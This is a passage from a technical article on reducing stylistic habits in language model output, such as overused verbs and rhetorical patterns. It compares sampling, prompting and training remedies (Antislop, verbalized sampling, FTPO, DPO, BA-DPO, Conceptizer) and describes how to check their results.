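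Their alternative, the Antislop sampler, waits until the whole unwanted phrase has appeared. It then returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1, and samples again from the tokens that are still reasonably likely. If the same token comes up again, the sampler keeps it. At full strength the sampler removed all the listed phrases, and the writing score rose slightly. Because every return discards text that the model has already generated, throughput fell by 69% with 1,000 listed phrases and by 96% with 8,000, although Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases.

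Lower strengths allow a word where nothing else fits. In the paper's example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99 against 0.0005 for "Mural". A strength of 0.2 cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099, which is still about twenty times as likely as "Mural", so the model will usually choose it. The slots where "explores" could appear always have good alternatives. There, the same strength would cut "explores" in the amplified case from 62% of the slots to about 1%, and "examines" would again take most of the difference.

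### In the prompt

In verbalized sampling, the model writes several responses with a probability for each, and a program then draws one response according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example prompt "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities." The method relies on the model describing a distribution better than it samples from one, as Jang and colleagues found for GPT-4o.

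Other tests of verbalized sampling have been less encouraging. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with asking for all the answers at once. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, verbalized sampling raised Llama 8B's coverage score from 92.4% to 93.8% but lowered GPT-4o's from 92.8% to 87.2%. When Arabi and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to sample from stated distributions, the method removed only 12% of the error. The probabilities the model wrote down were also wrong, with a median total variation distance of 0.71 from the target.

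None of these tests measured word choice, and a model asked for five abstracts with a probability for each could still use "explores" in all five. Asking it for verbs that fit one sentence, with a probability for each, would target the word choice directly. This would help with a preference learned in tuning only if the model can still describe ordinary usage after its own usage has changed.

Instructing the model to avoid the habit takes fewer resources. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) tested this on a sentence pattern rather than a word. The pattern was epanorthosis, a rhetorical figure in which speakers correct themselves, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Three Claude models, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, wrote 72 short Italian texts, half of them with an added line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the pattern.

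| Uses per 10,000 words | Without the instruction | With it | Reduction | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional texts | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

With the instruction, the average rate across the three models seems close to the human rate, which Boggia puts at about 14 for speeches and 12 for argument, but no single model matches it. Sonnet and Opus dropped to zero, while Haiku only halved its use. If Haiku supplied all the remaining cases in the speeches, its rate there was about 33, more than twice the human rate.

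An instruction also becomes less practical as the list of habits grows. Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid a long list of words has limited effect and may prompt it to use them.

Boggia also tried two remedies that need a program to count the pattern. Generating six drafts and keeping the one with the fewest uses cut the overall rate from 59.9 to 20.9. Having the model rewrite its draft in affirmative form cut the rate to zero. These figures come from two prompts per genre, and Boggia did not check whether the texts kept their meaning.

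Choosing among drafts can remove a word only if at least one draft lacks it. If a word has a 62% chance of appearing in each of six independent drafts, it appears in all six 6% of the time. At a 98% chance per draft, it appears in all six 89% of the time. The method therefore helps least with the strongest habits, whether tuning amplified an existing preference or created a new one.

### In training

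Retraining can change the probabilities themselves, but the right change depends on which stage favoured the word. If the cause was a reward gap, a larger β reduces its effect, but also weakens every other reward in the same proportion, including those for accuracy and helpfulness. Stopping training early has a similar drawback. The methods described earlier, namely preference matching, a separate weight for entropy and differential smoothing, act more directly on the concentration of probability.

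A larger β does not help if the model learned to overuse the word from the example answers in supervised fine-tuning. The reference model then already has the habit, and a stronger penalty keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. Developers have to filter the examples instead, as OpenAI did with creature words.

#### Repairing single tokens

Developers can also train a finished model against a list of its habits. Whenever the Antislop sampler goes back to replace a phrase, it records the preceding text, the rejected token and the likely alternatives. Paech and colleagues use these records in *final token preference optimisation* (FTPO). Its loss raises the alternatives' scores above the rejected token's and stops raising an alternative once it leads by 2 nats. Two other terms penalise changes to the scores, lightly for the tokens being compared and heavily for the rest of the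 vocabulary.

The comparison of FTPO with DPO at β = 0.1 used the same records. A different judge scored longer stories separately, and the diversity score is scaled so that the original model is at 100.

| Gemma 3 12B | Listed phrases removed | Writing score | Long-story score | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
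| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

DPO removed nearly as many phrases but left a more repetitive model, as the squeezing effect would predict. In a separate test with 1,000 phrases, raising β to 1 kept the quality loss below 1% but limited the reduction to 75%, compared with 94% for FTPO. FTPO also lowered Gemma's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.0% to 55.9% with 2,000 phrases. Llama 3.3 70B was prone to damage, so Paech and colleagues retrained only its output layer and removed 66% of the phrases.

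FTPO's loss has no target frequency. If the three alternatives in a four-verb slot each led "explores" by exactly 2 nats, "explores" would fill the slot about 4% of the time, a tenth of its share in the reference model. FTPO is therefore better suited to phrases that should be rare everywhere, such as "voice barely above a whisper", than to an ordinary verb that the model overuses.

Boggia's attempt to train the sentence pattern away shows that the training method can matter more than the data. Boggia used DPO to train an adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model) on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain sentences. It ranked the training pairs correctly, but its use of the pattern in new texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning of a second adapter, for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 797 plain sentences cut the rate from 75.4 to 1.7.

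The second adapter overshot the human rate, but a user can scale the weights it adds. At 75% strength, the rate in argumentative essays was 12.3, close to the human figure. The pattern disappeared from speeches at 50% strength, while 25% strength raised the rate in promotional texts from 68.5 to 96.0. The effect of each strength therefore needs to be measured separately in each genre.

#### Separating the raters' taste from the reward

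If raters are known to like a word for its own sake, developers can estimate that liking and keep it out of the reward. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, add one number, θ, to DPO's model of how raters choose:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂) + θ·(δ(y₁) − δ(y₂)))

Here r is the implicit reward, and δ is 1 if an answer has a declared attribute, such as the word "underscore", and 0 if it doesn't. When θ is positive, a comparison changes the model less if the answer with the word wins, because θ accounts for part of the win, and more if the answer without it wins.

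Ferrara and colleagues tested the method on answers signed with first names, using simulated raters who favoured some names. Llama-3.1-8B signed with a woman's name 47% of the time before preference training, 97% after DPO and 49% after BA-DPO, with no loss in judged quality. Across two models and two kinds of name, the method removed 81% to 95% of the shift that DPO caused. With real raters who favoured longer answers, it removed about half of the added length.

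The simulated raters' average bias was about 1.0 in log-odds, about ten times the gap of 0.096 that Juzek and Ward measured for a group of words. Distinguishing a gap that small from zero at two standard errors takes roughly 1,700 comparisons in which only one answer has the word, and a rare word will seldom appear in that many. Even if θ absorbed 80% of the gap, the remaining 0.019 would give the word 72% of an otherwise evenly balanced slot at β = 0.02.

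The developer also cannot tell from the ratings how much of the preference is bias. Ferrara and colleagues prove that a bias shared by all raters produces the same votes as a real advantage in quality. By default, their method keeps the attribute as common as it was in the reference model. It can prevent a reward from adding a preference for "delves into", but it preserves a preference that pretraining or supervised fine-tuning had already produced. To remove that earlier preference as well, the developer has to choose a target rate.

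#### Rewarding several synonyms

Ordinary next-token training treats every word other than the one in the text as a mistake. *Conceptizer*, the method for which Zheng and Shani built their synonym lists, adds a reward for matching the word's meaning. At selected positions, it sums the model's probability over groups of interchangeable words and trains the model towards the groups that contain the observed word and its accepted synonyms. The targets come from web text and the synonym judge, so in principle they can counteract an installed preference as well as an amplified one.

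Zheng and Shani compared the method with ordinary next-token training and with a control that gave each position the synonyms of some other word. For Llama 1B, the accepted synonyms received an average probability of 0.216% after ordinary training, 0.313% in the control and 0.464% with the correct synonyms, so part of the gain came from the extra loss regardless of which synonyms it used. The method also made the model slightly worse at predicting text in general, with a perplexity of 19.3 compared with 17.9 after ordinary training.

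Synonyms can gain probability as a group while the gap between them widens. After "practice the following sun", the base model gave "safety" and "protection" 32% each. Conceptizer moved them to 26% and 42%, while ordinary training moved them to 34% and 39%, so the gap grew more under Conceptizer, the method that rewards synonyms. Zheng and Shani report no counts of overused words. Their targets also cover only single-token words, which would exclude "delves into" in the earlier scoring example.

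Arabi and colleagues' group-based reward, described earlier, controls frequencies more directly, and it left scores on general tests almost unchanged. Supervised training on the target probabilities removed slightly less of the error and lowered the MMLU score from 58% to 48% and the score on an instruction-following test from 51% to 28%. For verbs, the target would be the share of each verb in human writing for each kind of slot, which Arabi and colleagues did not try.

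### Checking the repair

The first check is to score the same slots again after the repair, with the same candidates and comparison verbs. The slope of the repaired model's log-odds against the base model's should return to about 1 if the habit was amplified, and the shift should return to about 0 if it was installed. The set's total probability matters too, because the repair may have made the slots rarer without changing the word's share of them.

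Measuring how often a model uses a word takes a large sample of generated text. In Juzek and Ward's test of Llama, "underscore" occurred 125 times per million words, which is about 25 times in 200,000 words. Detecting a halving of that rate takes roughly 200,000 words from each version of the model.

#### Replacement habits

A falling count for the listed words does not show what replaced them. Comparing the shares of all the synonyms in the same slot shows whether "examines" has taken over from "explores". Finding new overused words elsewhere requires compiling the whole list again from new output.

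Paech and colleagues expected new habits to appear, and their software can repeat the search after the first round of bans. However, the published settings for the 2,000-phrase run allow no automatic additions in later rounds. Reassuringly, lexical diversity stayed between 95% and 102% of the original level in the main FTPO runs, and the repaired Gemma's list of overused words and phrases was closer to those of human authors than any other tested model's list.

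Ferrara and colleagues saw one habit replace another when they used R-DPO, a version of DPO that penalises length. With the penalty at its published strength, average answer length fell to 138 tokens, but 70% of answers contained Markdown formatting, compared with 62% under ordinary DPO. Raters had favoured both length and formatting, so training could still increase formatting when length was penalised. Similarly, suppressing one word that raters take as a sign of quality could increase the use of another.

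#### Human baselines and unfamiliar prompts

The goal is the human rate for the genre, which may be well above zero. For a word slot, the passages collected for the paired measurement give this rate, because each contains the verb that a person chose. For a habit outside the slots, the baseline must come from comparable human texts. In Boggia's English comparison, Claude models used the self-correcting pattern 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, compared with 14.9 for people, but 1.3 times in informal answers to questions, compared with 8.2 for people. Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested. If both are real, a blanket ban on the pattern would improve the speeches but make the informal answers even less like human ones.

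The counting method can distort the human baseline. Two annotators checked a simpler version of Boggia's detector and found that 82% of its hits in model text were true self-corrections, compared with 17% in human text. If the same error applied to the Italian human rates of 12 and 14 per 10,000 words, only about two of those uses would be real, not counting any the detector missed. A model adjusted to match the raw rates would then still overuse the pattern.

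The final test should use prompts unlike those used for the repair. Paech and colleagues obtained similar results on 96 creative-writing prompts from another collection, but they caution that overused phrases differ between creative and professional writing. A repair based on stories should therefore be tested on abstracts, emails and answers to questions before it is used for them. Some prompts should also call for the suppressed word. At a strength of 0.4, the sampler that Paech and colleagues tested removed about 90% of the listed phrases from ordinary stories, but it freely allowed a listed phrase when the prompt asked for a story that used it exactly three times.
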